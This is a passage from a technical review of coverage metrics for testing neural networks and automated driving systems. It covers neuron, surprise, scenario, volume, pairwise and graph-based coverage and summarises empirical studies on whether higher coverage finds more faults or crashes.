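Chen, Yan and colleagues concluded that likelihood-based surprise coverage was the most promising of the seven criteria, because it correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial examples on five of the nine combinations. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a significant positive correlation in only 3 of 30 cases.

Results disagree much less when test suites contain only natural inputs. Chen, Yan and colleagues found correlations for likelihood-based surprise coverage of −0.21 to 0.12 on such inputs. The high figures all come from suites that included altered images.

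Natural images tend to fill the lower buckets of the surprise range, and altered images can fill the higher ones, so a suite with both kinds gets a higher surprise-coverage score than a suite with only natural images. If the altered images also cause most of the errors, coverage and errors will rise together. The higher score then reflects the presence of altered images, which the tester probably already knew about.

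The result also depends on the upper bound, which the tester chooses. Chen, Yan and colleagues first set it at the highest surprise value of any test input, so that every image counted. Then they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth. For LeNet-5 and one type of adversarial example, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08. For ResNet-20, it fell from 0.71 to −0.86. Many of the adversarial examples probably exceeded the new bound, so a suite with more of them had fewer images to fill the buckets. The bound is meant to exclude irrelevant images, so a tester who uses it as intended could get the opposite result from one who doesn't.

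Grouping surprise values into buckets can also hide a real difference. For VGG-16, many adversarial examples were more surprising than the natural photographs, but their surprise values were so close together that they filled only a few buckets. Surprise coverage therefore lost most of the information that separated the two kinds of image.

### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with higher coverage are harder to fool, using 100 networks that classify digits or small photographs. They trained 25 networks, attacked each with three methods for making adversarial examples, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each method, which produced the other 75.

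They estimated robustness in two ways. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a lower value suggests a more stable network. The CLEVER score estimates how much the input must change before the network's answer can change, so a higher value is better.

To compare these with coverage, they used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of networks ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs)

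Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, a measure of robustness (−0.16 to −0.29). At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Strong-activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with the CLEVER score on photographs, but not on digits.

Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test suite through every network for a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. Their results therefore don't show whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. A large network with many rarely used neurons may get low coverage whether or not it is robust. The correlations also varied between families of networks, and the GoogLeNet family often gave results opposite to the others.

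Their second experiment is closer to what a developer would do. They measured how much the adversarial examples raised the test suite's coverage and how much retraining changed the network's robustness. The two weren't positively correlated for any criterion, and for top-k coverage the correlation with the CLEVER score on photographs was negative. Dong and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Programmers fix a bug by changing a few lines, but retraining can change the whole network, so the new one may have weaknesses that the old one didn't.

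They also found that neuron, k-multisection, top-k and surprise measures tended to rise and fall together, while boundary and strong-activation coverage formed a separate pair. High scores on four criteria from the first group are therefore much weaker evidence than high scores on four independent criteria.

### Ranking images by uncertainty

If the aim is to find mistakes cheaply, testers can skip coverage and label the images that the network is least sure about. DeepGini, a method by Feng and colleagues, does this for classifiers. It takes the probabilities p that the network gives to each class and calculates

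uncertainty = 1 − Σ p²

If a network gives the traffic light in one image a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. If it gives each color a 50% chance in another image, the uncertainty is 0.5, so testers label that image first.

Byun and colleagues' steering experiments support this approach, since the most uncertain images caused failures far more often than randomly chosen ones. A steering network outputs an angle rather than class probabilities, so it needs a different measure of uncertainty from DeepGini's.

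However, testers can't tell from a ranking when to stop. The top of the list can also fill up with fifty pictures of the same foggy junction, so a high failure rate may come from very few faults. Most seriously, a ranking misses confident mistakes, which testers most need to find. If a network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post with 99% confidence, the image will be near the bottom of the list.

### Testing the tests with altered networks

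Mutation testing measures more directly how well a test suite detects faults. Testers make faulty versions of the network, called mutants, for example by changing some weights or corrupting the training data. A suite "kills" a mutant when it detects the fault, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, describe four definitions of killing:

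- **Any output.** The mutant gives a different output from the original on at least one test.
- **Any mistake.** The mutant gets at least one test wrong that the original got right.
- **Class by class.** The rule is the same as for any mistake, but testers apply it separately to each class. If a mutant misreads a green traffic light, the suite has killed it for green lights but not yet for red ones.
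- **Statistical.** Testers train several copies of both the original and the mutant. The suite kills the mutant if there is a statistically significant and large enough difference in accuracy.

TEASMA, a method for judging whether a test suite is adequate, uses mutants to estimate how well the suite detects faults. Its developers, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, compared several mutation scores with the fault detection rate. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, the class-by-class score correlated most strongly with that rate. The faults were again groups of similar mispredictions, so this is the kind of evidence neuron coverage mostly lacks.

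The statistical definition is the only one of the four that allows for randomness in training, but it shares NLC's defect that adding tests can lower the score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues trained 20 copies each of a digit network and a mutant. A suite of 800 images killed the mutant, but the mutant survived when they added another 100 images. The new images were presumably easy for both networks or hard for both, so they diluted the difference in accuracy.

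They propose comparing the copies on one image at a time. If 17 of 20 original copies and 11 of 20 mutant copies get an image right, a difference this large would arise by chance with probability 0.082, so the image doesn't kill the mutant. If 18 original copies get it right, the probability is 0.031 and the image kills the mutant. A suite kills the mutant if at least one of its images does, so a suite that kills the mutant still kills it after more images are added.

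But this rule may be too easy to satisfy. In a suite of thousands of images, one could "kill" a mutant by chance, even if the mutant is no worse than the original. Testers can reduce this problem by requiring several killing images, which the researchers allow but have not yet tested. Testers would also have to train many copies of a large driving network or damage its weights directly. Damaging the weights takes far less computation but may not resemble the faults that real development produces.

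### From small pictures to driving

The studies by Aghababaeyan and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues used only small images, each with one correct label. Chen, Yan and colleagues tested two steering networks, which are closer to real driving, and their results on natural images are no more favourable to coverage. But both networks predate the 2020 study and use recordings from a single source. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed generalising across tasks and models and the lack of standardised evaluation as open problems for coverage-guided testing.

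Perception networks in vehicles also make the experiment harder to design. A digit network is either right or wrong about an image, but an object detector might find nine cars, miss a cyclist and report a pedestrian who isn't there in one frame. Researchers would have to decide whether that is one failure or two, and whether a box drawn half a metre too far left also counts as a failure.

They would also need to change how they group failures. VGG-16's features describe the whole image, so two frames from the same street could end up in one group even if the network missed a child in one and a traffic light in the other. Grouping the missed objects by type, size, distance and lighting would give a fault count that is more useful to engineers. Geometric diversity has the same problem, because a distant pedestrian may barely affect the score.

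## How is coverage of road scenarios calculated?

Scenario coverage describes situations on the road, whereas neuron criteria describe activity inside a network and image features describe the contents of a picture. Engineers can therefore calculate scenario coverage without access to the vehicle's software. Listing the situations to test is hard because traffic varies continuously. The gap between two cars might be 12 metres, 12.1 or 12.15, and someone has to decide which of these count as the same test.

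### From a sentence to a test

In 2018, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed three levels of detail for describing a scenario. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, call these levels widely accepted in industry and academia. A motorway cut-in, for example, could look like this:

| Level | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A vehicle changes lane into the space ahead of the ADS |
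| Logical | A range for each parameter | ADS speed 80 to 120 km/h, gap 5 to 45 m |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | ADS speed 97 km/h, gap 14 m |

A simulator or a test track can run only concrete scenarios. But a logical scenario contains infinitely many of them, so the share tested would always be practically zero. Coverage calculations therefore group concrete scenarios and count the groups.

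Many engineers decide which parameters a scenario needs by using the six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project that presented its method in 2019.

| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout and surface | Three lanes, slight bend |
| 2 | Signs, barriers and other infrastructure | 120 km/h limit |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks narrow the right-hand lane |
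| 4 | Vehicles, people and other moving objects | A van cuts in |
| 5 | Weather and light | Rain at dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio warning about a queue ahead |

According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), the project used the layers to break the driving environment into logical scenarios, then explored these in simulation, on proving grounds and on public roads. The layers make some omissions easy to notice. For example, a list of scenarios with nothing in layer 3 has no roadworks. However, the layers don't specify which bends or kinds of rain to include.

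### Categories, bins and volumes

The simplest calculation uses functional scenarios:

category coverage = (categories with at least one test) / (categories on the list)

Under this formula, a gentle cut-in on a dry afternoon counts as much as a tight one in fog.

Parameter coverage looks inside a logical scenario. Engineers divide each range into bins and calculate

parameter coverage = (bins with at least one test) / (all bins for that parameter)

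*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of the approach angle this way, because its 1,000 or more simulated scenarios fill all eight angle bins.

Measuring coverage one parameter at a time can miss many untested combinations. Suppose the cut-in has four speed bins of 10 km/h and four gap bins of 10 m, and the engineers run four tests: 85 km/h with a 10 m gap, 95 with 20, 105 with 30, and 115 with 40. Every speed bin and every gap bin contains a test, so coverage is 100% for both parameters. But speed and gap together make 16 cells, and the tests reach only four. None of the tests combines a high speed with a short gap, the combination most likely to end in a crash.

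de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, point out this limitation in a metric by Weissensteiner and colleagues. That metric breaks the ODD into logical scenarios and builds up a total from the coverage of each parameter, without considering combinations of values. It also assumes that the logical scenarios on the list cover the whole ODD.

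Volume coverage takes all the parameters together. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, treat each parameter as one dimension of a space. The total volume is the product of all the continuous ranges, multiplied by the number of combinations of any discrete values, such as types of vehicle. A single test is a point and has no volume, so they place a box around it that extends by a tolerance w in both directions along each continuous dimension:

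box volume = 2w₁ × 2w₂ × … × 2wₙ

volume coverage = (volume inside the boxes) / (total volume)

The cut-in has a range of 40 km/h and a range of 40 m, so its total volume is 1,600. The tolerance determines how many boxes fit into it, and therefore what 16 evenly spaced tests are worth:

| Tolerance | Boxes needed for 100% | Coverage from 16 tests |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 km/h and ±5 m | 16 | 100% |
| ±2.5 km/h and ±2.5 m | 64 | 25% |
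| ±1 km/h and ±1 m | 400 | 4% |

Halving every tolerance multiplies the number of tests by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of continuous parameters, so ten parameters require 1,024 times as many tests. A wide tolerance requires fewer tests, but with a tolerance of ±5 m, for example, testers assume that a car that can handle a 10 m gap can also handle any gap between 5 and 15 m.

Zhao and colleagues also count a box as covered only if the vehicle passed the test there. Most other scenario metrics count a test whether or not the vehicle passed. A vehicle that failed half its tests could therefore score 100% on those metrics and 50% on Zhao's.

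A method by Glasmacher and colleagues, which the 2025 review also describes, surrounds each recorded scenario with an ellipsoid instead of a box. It then divides the ellipsoids' combined volume by an estimate of the maximum that volume could reach. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the growth in volume as recordings accumulate, and on that curve coverage reaches 100% only with infinite data. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae argued in 2015 that a useful metric should be a percentage and that 100% should be realistically achievable. Glasmacher's metric meets only the first condition, and a count of kilometres driven meets neither.

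### Covering every pair

Weather, light and the type of vehicle cutting in also matter in a cut-in. If each has four possible values, adding them to the four speed bins and four gap bins gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of all five factors. Each additional factor with four values would multiply that number by four.

Combinatorial coverage avoids this growth by considering only t factors at a time:

t-way coverage = (value combinations of any t factors that appear in at least one test) / (all value combinations of any t factors)

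For pairs, t is 2. Five factors make 10 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 value combinations, so there are 160 value pairs to cover. A single test covers ten of them at once, and 16 well-chosen tests are enough for all 160. In this set, each cell is one test:

| ADS speed | Gap 5–15 m | Gap 15–25 m | Gap 25–35 m | Gap 35–45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90 km/h | Dry, day, car | Rain, dusk, van | Fog, lit night, lorry | Snow, unlit night, motorcycle |
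| 90–100 km/h | Rain, lit night, motorcycle | Dry, unlit night, lorry | Snow, day, van | Fog, dusk, car |
| 100–110 km/h | Fog, unlit night, van | Snow, lit night, car | Dry, dusk, motorcycle | Rain, day, lorry |
| 110–120 km/h | Snow, dusk, lorry | Fog, day, motorcycle | Rain, unlit night, car | Dry, lit night, van |

Since 16 × 10 = 160, every pair appears exactly once. No smaller set would do, because speed and gap alone have 16 value pairs. The same tests score very differently when t changes:

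| Factors taken together | Combinations on the list | Covered by the 16 tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| 3 | 640 | 160 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 80 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |

Pairwise testing is very efficient if no failure needs more than two factors. If a failure needs three, these tests will probably miss it. For instance, the 16 tests include snow on an unlit road only with a gap of at least 35 m, so a car that brakes too late for a 10 m gap in those conditions would pass them all.

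The reduction grows with the number of factors. Twenty factors with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 value pairs and 30,780 triples.

### Weights and impossible combinations

Cheng and colleagues' projection coverage addresses two problems with ordinary pairwise coverage. Pairwise coverage requires only one test of fog at night and one of a dry afternoon, though engineers may want many more tests of fog at night. It also doesn't account for combinations that can't occur.

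Experts give each value a whole-number weight. The number of tests that a combination needs is the product of its weights. If fog and unlit roads both have a weight of 3 and every other value has a weight of 1, fog on an unlit road needs nine tests and fog in daylight needs three. For every possible combination of k factors, testers then add up

projection coverage = Σ min(tests run, tests required) / Σ tests required

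Taking the smaller of the two numbers stops a surplus in one combination from making up for a shortage in another. If every weight is 1 and every combination is possible, the result equals ordinary k-way coverage.

One example in the paper has three factors with three values each, and six data points that fall into only three of the 27 combinations. With equal weights, coverage of the full combinations is 3/27, or 11%. With the same six data points, a rule that excludes six combinations as impossible raises coverage to 3/21, or 14%. Giving two of the values a weight of 3 instead lowers it to 5/75, or 6.7% (the paper prints 1/13, an arithmetic error).

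They also tried the method on images for a network that detects the car ahead. The six factors were weather (three values), road shape (straight or curved), the number of lanes, the car's lane, whether there was a vehicle ahead, and whether there was an oncoming vehicle. These have 70 value pairs, but only 69 are possible because a car can't be in the second lane of a one-lane road. Five existing images left many pairs uncovered. The tool selected six more combinations, each meant to raise coverage as much as possible, and a simulator produced the images. The 11 images covered all 69 pairs.

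An exclusion can also change which tests are needed. Suppose the engineers decide that nobody rides a motorcycle in snow. This rules out the top right-hand test in the cut-in table, which was the only test to cover nine other pairs. Deleting it leaves 150 of 159 pairs covered, or 94%, and the engineers need two new tests to get back to 100%.

Cheng and colleagues leave the weights to experts or authorities, which is reasonable because the formula does not indicate which conditions are dangerous. But a developer who chooses the weights could assign low weights to conditions that are expensive to test.

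### Classification trees for recorded drives

Engineers can choose what happens in a simulation, but on the road they have to find out afterwards what they have recorded. Schallau and colleagues automate this with a tree of features. Their software works in four steps:

1. It cuts a recorded drive into segments, such as one junction or one stretch of road between junctions.
2. It checks each segment against logical formulas. A segment counts as a junction, for instance, if the car was in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments.
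3. It follows the branches of the tree whose formulas are true. The resulting set of features is the segment's scenario class.
4. It divides the number of classes found by the number that the tree allows.

The simplest example is a left turn at a T-junction with an oncoming car and a pedestrian crossing the road. If the turning car could either turn left or go straight on, and the oncoming car and the pedestrian could each be present or absent, there are 2³ = 8 classes. One recorded segment covers one class, so coverage is 12.5%.

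The tree excludes some impossible classes. Suppose the features are a multi-lane road, overtaking and a lane change. A plain list of three yes-or-no features gives eight classes, but in three of them a car overtakes or changes lanes on a single-lane road. A tree that puts overtaking and lane changes under the multi-lane branch allows only the other five.

Schallau and colleagues tested this on 100 five-minute runs in the CARLA driving simulator, with up to 200 vehicles each. They analysed each run from every vehicle's viewpoint, which gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. They then calculated coverage for the full tree and for parts of it.

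| Features counted | Coverage of the same recordings |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and amount of traffic | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different environments | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Road layout, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

More driving would have increased coverage only slowly. When segments were classified by road layout, signs and other road users, three-quarters of them fell into 15 of the 175 classes found. Some of the gaps came from the simulated towns. Across three maps, the only yield sign was on a small side road, so the recordings never combined a yield sign with heavy traffic. More driving on that road would probably not have changed this, but a different map might have done so quickly.

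With the full tree, 3,702 classes were still unseen, far too many to read through, so the researchers also listed the pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five. This list is more useful to a test planner than the 26% figure. However, the researchers had the exact position of every object from the CARLA simulator. On a real road, sensor errors could put a segment in the wrong class.

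An older technique is the classification tree method, in which engineers split the possible inputs into classes and design tests from them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that the automotive sector uses it extensively, but argues that an ODD is too complex for a tree and needs a more general structure. A tree places each feature under one parent, which is awkward for features such as standing water, which depends on both the weather and the road surface.

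### Do the recordings cover the ODD, and do the scenarios cover the recordings?

A developer who extracts scenarios from recordings can miss a situation because the cars never met it or because the software didn't recognise it. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes separate metrics for these two cases.

To find out whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD, they label each scenario with tags, such as "lorry" or "vehicle behind in the left lane". They then count how many scenarios in each category have each tag:

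tag coverage = Σ min(n, scenarios in the category with that tag) / (n × categories × tags)

The tester chooses n, the number of examples required for each combination of category and tag.

To find out whether the scenarios cover the recordings, they calculate

time coverage = (recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario) / (all recorded moments)

They also calculate the share of nearby road users that take part in at least one scenario.

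They tried these metrics on HighD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They used ten categories and 18 tags, and treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ADS. The software found 102,308 cases of following a vehicle at a steady speed but only 819 of merging into an occupied lane. Tag coverage was 100% for n = 10 and, calculated from the counts they published, 97% for n = 100 and 88% for n = 1,000.

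Time coverage was about 75%. In the other quarter of the recorded moments, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything that matched the ten categories. Adding a "no vehicle ahead" category would raise the figure to 100%, which is fair because driving in an empty lane is a real situation. But de Gelder and colleagues warn that using just two categories, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also produce 100% while giving almost no information about what happened. Software errors can also raise the figure, because a falsely detected cut-in still covers the moments assigned to it.

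The share of road users covered depends on which ones count as nearby. It was 100% for vehicles within 10 m ahead in the same lane, but fell substantially when vehicles in other lanes also counted. A vehicle two lanes away could never be covered, because none of the ten scenario categories included a vehicle in that position.

Improving one kind of coverage can also make the other harder to achieve. Adding rare categories helps to account for every moment of the recordings, but each new category then needs examples with all 18 tags. Some of those examples may not exist, since a cut-in is unlikely on a road with one lane. Even full coverage of both kinds would apply only to the ODD as the developer described it, which may differ from the roads where the vehicle is used.

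### Comparing traffic scenes as graphs

Tags and categories also handle crowded scenes poorly. A cut-in involves two vehicles, but nine others may surround them, and a list with a separate factor for each would be enormous. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent each moment of traffic as a graph. Every road user is a node, and an edge between two nodes records whether one is following the other, travelling beside it in another lane or coming the other way. The graph can have any number of nodes, so nobody has to decide in advance how many vehicles matter.

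They drew 18 small graphs by hand for common patterns of two to five vehicles, such as a queue at a junction or a vehicle moving out from in front of another (a cut-out). They then used a standard algorithm to search for these patterns in 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset of recordings from six American cities, and in 2,050 scenes they had generated in CARLA.

| Pattern | Argoverse (real) | CARLA (simulated) |
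|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% of scenes | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

A developer who tested only on these simulated scenes would test almost no cut-outs at junctions. There can also be gaps within a pattern that both datasets contain. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and another alongside, the simulation had too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 m/s.

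These comparisons are more informative than the overall "node coverage" figure of 62%, for which the paper gives no formula. But they use only real recordings as the reference, so a situation missing from both datasets doesn't appear as a gap. Most of the analysis also treats each moment separately, so it can show that a van is ahead of the car but not how hard the van braked over the previous three seconds.

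To avoid drawing patterns by hand, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. They suggest checking coverage by looking for groups of similar scenes that include many real scenes but no simulated ones, though they don't report a percentage for it.

### Why two developers' percentages don't compare

In the framework that the European project SUNRISE developed for assessing automated driving systems, engineers use coverage when they select scenarios from a database and again after the tests, to decide whether the results are enough for a safety case or more tests are needed. de Gelder and colleagues say in their 2025 review that no single metric can do all this, because different metrics may measure weather conditions, parameter ranges or the behaviour of other road users. They add that a low score needs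 investigating before anyone acts on it, because the missing scenarios might be a dangerous gap or might be impossible, such as rain inside a tunnel.

The 16 cut-in tests show how much depends on the list. They cover every value pair on the original one. With the same tests and a different list, pair coverage changes:

| List | Value pairs | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five factors | 160 | 160 | 100% |
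| Eight bins each for speed and gap | 304 | 160 | 53% |
| A sixth factor with four road shapes, all tests on a straight road | 240 | 180 | 75% |

Exclusions, by contrast, can raise coverage. A developer who skipped the four tests in snow would cover 120 of the 160 pairs, or 75%. If the developer then removed snow from the ODD, the list would shrink to 144 pairs and coverage would rise to 83% without any new tests. This is legitimate if the vehicle will not drive in snow. But comparing the 83% with another company's 75% would be misleading if that company's vehicle does drive in snow.

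Existing standards don't settle these choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, requires well-defined coverage of the conditions of use but leaves the boundaries between bins to more specific standards or expert judgement. ISO 34503 and ISO 34504 provide a common vocabulary for describing ODDs and tagging scenarios, but developers who use it can still disagree about how many kinds of rain to test.

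Some published "coverage" scores can't be converted into a share of bins or pairs covered. For example, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, rate methods of generating scenarios with an "ODD Coverage Score", which is an average of marks from a scoring guide.

To compare two developers fairly, an assessor would need their concrete scenarios as well as their coverage percentages. The assessor could then sort both sets of tests into the same bins, apply the same exclusions and recalculate both percentages.

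## Does covering more scenarios find more failures?

A team that tests more kinds of road scenario would hope to find more of its vehicle's failures. Whether it does depends partly on what it is trying to cover. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on finding critical scenarios, meaning those that could lead to harm, and distinguished three kinds of coverage:

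- **Scenario space:** how much of the range of possible scenarios the tests explored.
- **Critical scenarios:** the share of all the critical scenarios in that space that the tests found.
- **Weaknesses:** the share of the system's weaknesses, and of the conditions that trigger them, that the tests revealed.

Suppose engineers test 12 of the 16 combinations of speed and gap in a motorway cut-in, which covers 75% of the scenario space. If the car would crash in three of the 16 and they tested only one of those, they have covered 33% of the critical scenarios. Suppose the car also has two weaknesses, braking too late at short gaps and failing to see motorcycles at night. Tests that used only vans could reveal at most the first. The engineers can calculate the 75%, but they can't calculate the share of critical scenarios covered or weaknesses found without already knowing every failure.

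Zhang and colleagues consider coverage of weaknesses the most important of the three, and describe several ways that tests can cover the scenario space well and still miss weaknesses. A critical scenario may lie between two tests, or the simulator may not be realistic enough to reproduce the danger. The tester may also measure danger too narrowly, for example by looking only at the time until the car hits something ahead, which misses side collisions. Even if the tests find every critical scenario in the space, the description of the space may leave others out. If the van always holds a constant speed, no test can reveal what happens when it cuts in and then brakes.

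### A simulated car in 216 situations

Hawkins and Alexander tested whether covering more situations finds more faults. In their simulation, a car drives around a small network of roads, T-junctions and dead ends until it reaches a target location. The program records an accident if the car hits a parked or moving car, leaves the road, or crosses the centre line without good reason.

They planted 20 faults and used seven that were relatively easy to detect. Two of these misplaced the points the car steers towards, three weakened its detection of road markings, and two affected overtaking.

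The researchers defined 216 classes of situation using three distances: from the last junction to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's starting point to the target. The coverage-guided program generated 20,000 random maps but simulated a map only if no earlier one belonged to the same class. The random program had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated. Both programs ran each simulated map seven times, once with each fault, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment five times.

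| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of situation covered | About 80% | 36% |
| Maps simulated | About 170 | 218 |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

Doubling the coverage revealed no extra faults. Individually, the coverage-guided maps were slightly better at revealing faults, but the random program ran more maps in the same time. The biggest difference was for the two overtaking faults, where the share of runs that revealed them was 16 percentage points higher with the coverage-guided maps, compared with 3 to 6 points higher for the other five faults. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because the coverage-guided maps had longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake. If so, a tester might have got the same benefit by just choosing longer routes.

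In a second experiment, they generated between 200 and 2,500 candidate maps, which gave sets of maps with coverage between 38% and 68%. Coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in the share of runs that found a fault (r² = 0.17). However, coverage could be useful even if that share doesn't rise with it, because a new situation might reveal a fault that no other situation can and still barely change the share.

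### Why coverage made so little difference

One explanation the researchers give is that the faults were too easy to find. With 218 random maps, the chance of revealing a fault is 99% if it shows up on one map in 50, but only 20% if it shows up on one map in 1,000. Coverage-based testing can therefore improve much on random testing only when faults are rare. None were rare in this experiment, where a fifth of the random maps each revealed all seven faults.

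The car also had an accident in about a third of runs even without a planted fault. The researchers counted a fault as found if its code ran and an accident happened in the same run, so some of the accidents they counted probably had other causes. They had left out the harder faults because accidents unrelated to the faults would have hidden them.

Finally, the criteria were indirect, because all three are distances and none describes what the other cars are doing. A different criterion might have worked better. In *PhysCov*, Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023) report a high positive correlation between crashes found and a coverage measure based on the vehicle's physical surroundings.

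Hawkins and Alexander expect situation coverage to help more with mature, complex systems. This is plausible because the faults left in a mature system should be rarer, but their experiment doesn't test it. Some evidence suggests that scenario variety matters for certain faults. In *FaultGene* (2026), sensor faults had relatively little effect when the vehicle was following another and the most effect when it was overtaking, so a test suite that mostly tests vehicle following would make such a system look more robust to sensor faults than it is.

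### Two vehicles at a T-junction

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a similar comparison in the more realistic CARLA simulator. The test car had one camera, a neural network that detects vehicles, and an emergency brake. In each run, a second vehicle approached a T-junction so that the two would meet. The runs varied across twelve combinations of routes and eight road and weather properties, such as fog and friction, with six levels each. The coverage-guided program counted how often it had used each value and favoured the least used.

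The table shows the number of crashes in 100 runs, with one planted fault at a time.

| Planted fault | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| The car ignores a vehicle unless the network is at least 95% confident | 58 | 69 |
| The car ignores a vehicle that isn't in the centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| The car brakes only when the other vehicle is extremely close | 37 | 40 |

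Each of the three planted faults raised the number of crashes under both methods. Random testing produced slightly more crashes with every fault, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is much the same result as in the earlier experiment, and it has much the same main limitation, which is that the car wasn't a mature system. It crashed in 30 of 100 runs with no planted fault.

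Tahir and Alexander argue that coverage also made the crash rate for each situation more reliable, because the coverage-guided program tested all twelve about equally often. The random program spread its runs so unevenly that some situations had a crash rate of 100%. Reliable rates would help an engineer decide what to fix first. But 100 runs over twelve situations is only about eight each, so a situation with a true crash rate of 30% could easily show 13% or 50%.

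### Pairwise tests against a search for crashes

Testers can also search for crashes directly. A genetic algorithm starts with random tests, keeps those that come closest to a crash, and combines and alters their parameters to make the next generation of tests.

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared search-based testing with combinatorial and random testing on two prototypes of automatic emergency braking, AEB1 and AEB2, in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*. Emergency braking is a driver-assistance function rather than a full ADS, but an ADS has to handle the same situations. The tests ran in an industrial simulator and used scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians.

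One pedestrian crossed from the right and another from the left. The researchers distinguished five types of crash. The car could hit the vehicle ahead, or hit either pedestrian with its front or its side. The figures for random testing and search are averages over ten test suites.

| Method | Tests per suite | AEB1: crashes | AEB1: crash types | AEB2: crashes | AEB2: crash types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
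| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Search | 897 to 1,024 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Pairwise | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Three-way | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The search caused by far the most crashes per test, but the pairwise suite found more types of crash. On AEB2, the ten search suites caused 3,967 crashes in total, but the front of the car did not hit the pedestrian from the left in any of them. The pairwise suite found that type of crash with 978 tests.

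Klück and colleagues explain how a search can miss a type of crash. On AEB1, the pedestrian from the right was easier to hit, because parked vehicles could hide this pedestrian, who also had less road to cross before reaching the car's path. The search therefore concentrated on those scenarios and became less likely to produce a crash with the other pedestrian. It covered about 75% of value pairs, compared with 80% for random testing and 100% for the pairwise suite.

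Coverage doesn't explain all of the results, though. The search covered fewer pairs than random testing but found slightly more types of crash. There was only one pairwise suite, so its result may have been luck. The three-way suite found all five types on both systems, but it was more than 20 times as large as the others. On AEB1, the ten random suites combined also found all five, with less than half as many tests as the three-way suite.

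In the AEB2 results, the front of the car hit the pedestrian from the left in 1.3% of the three-way tests but in none of the 9,780 random tests. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The programs must have generated different mixes of scenarios, even though they started from the same list of parameters, and this may explain some of the advantage of combinatorial testing.

Klück and colleagues consider combinatorial testing and search complementary. They suggest that random testing may be enough early in development. Search may then suit engineers who want to find failures quickly as they develop a feature, and combinatorial testing may suit final assessment. The US standards agency NIST lists this study as an example, but the study does not support NIST's stronger claim that coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are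 adequate.

### How a search leaves regions unexamined

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) give a more general reason why a search can miss failures. They tested an industrial valet-parking system from Bosch in the Prescan simulator, with a pedestrian crossing the car's path. Each test had three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and when the pedestrian started walking.

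The search measured danger by how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was going at that moment. It looked for the Pareto front, which is the set of tests that no other test beat on both measures. On a graph of the two measures, the failures fill an area, but the Pareto front is only a line along its edge. As the search improves, its tests gather near this line and leave the rest of the area without tests.

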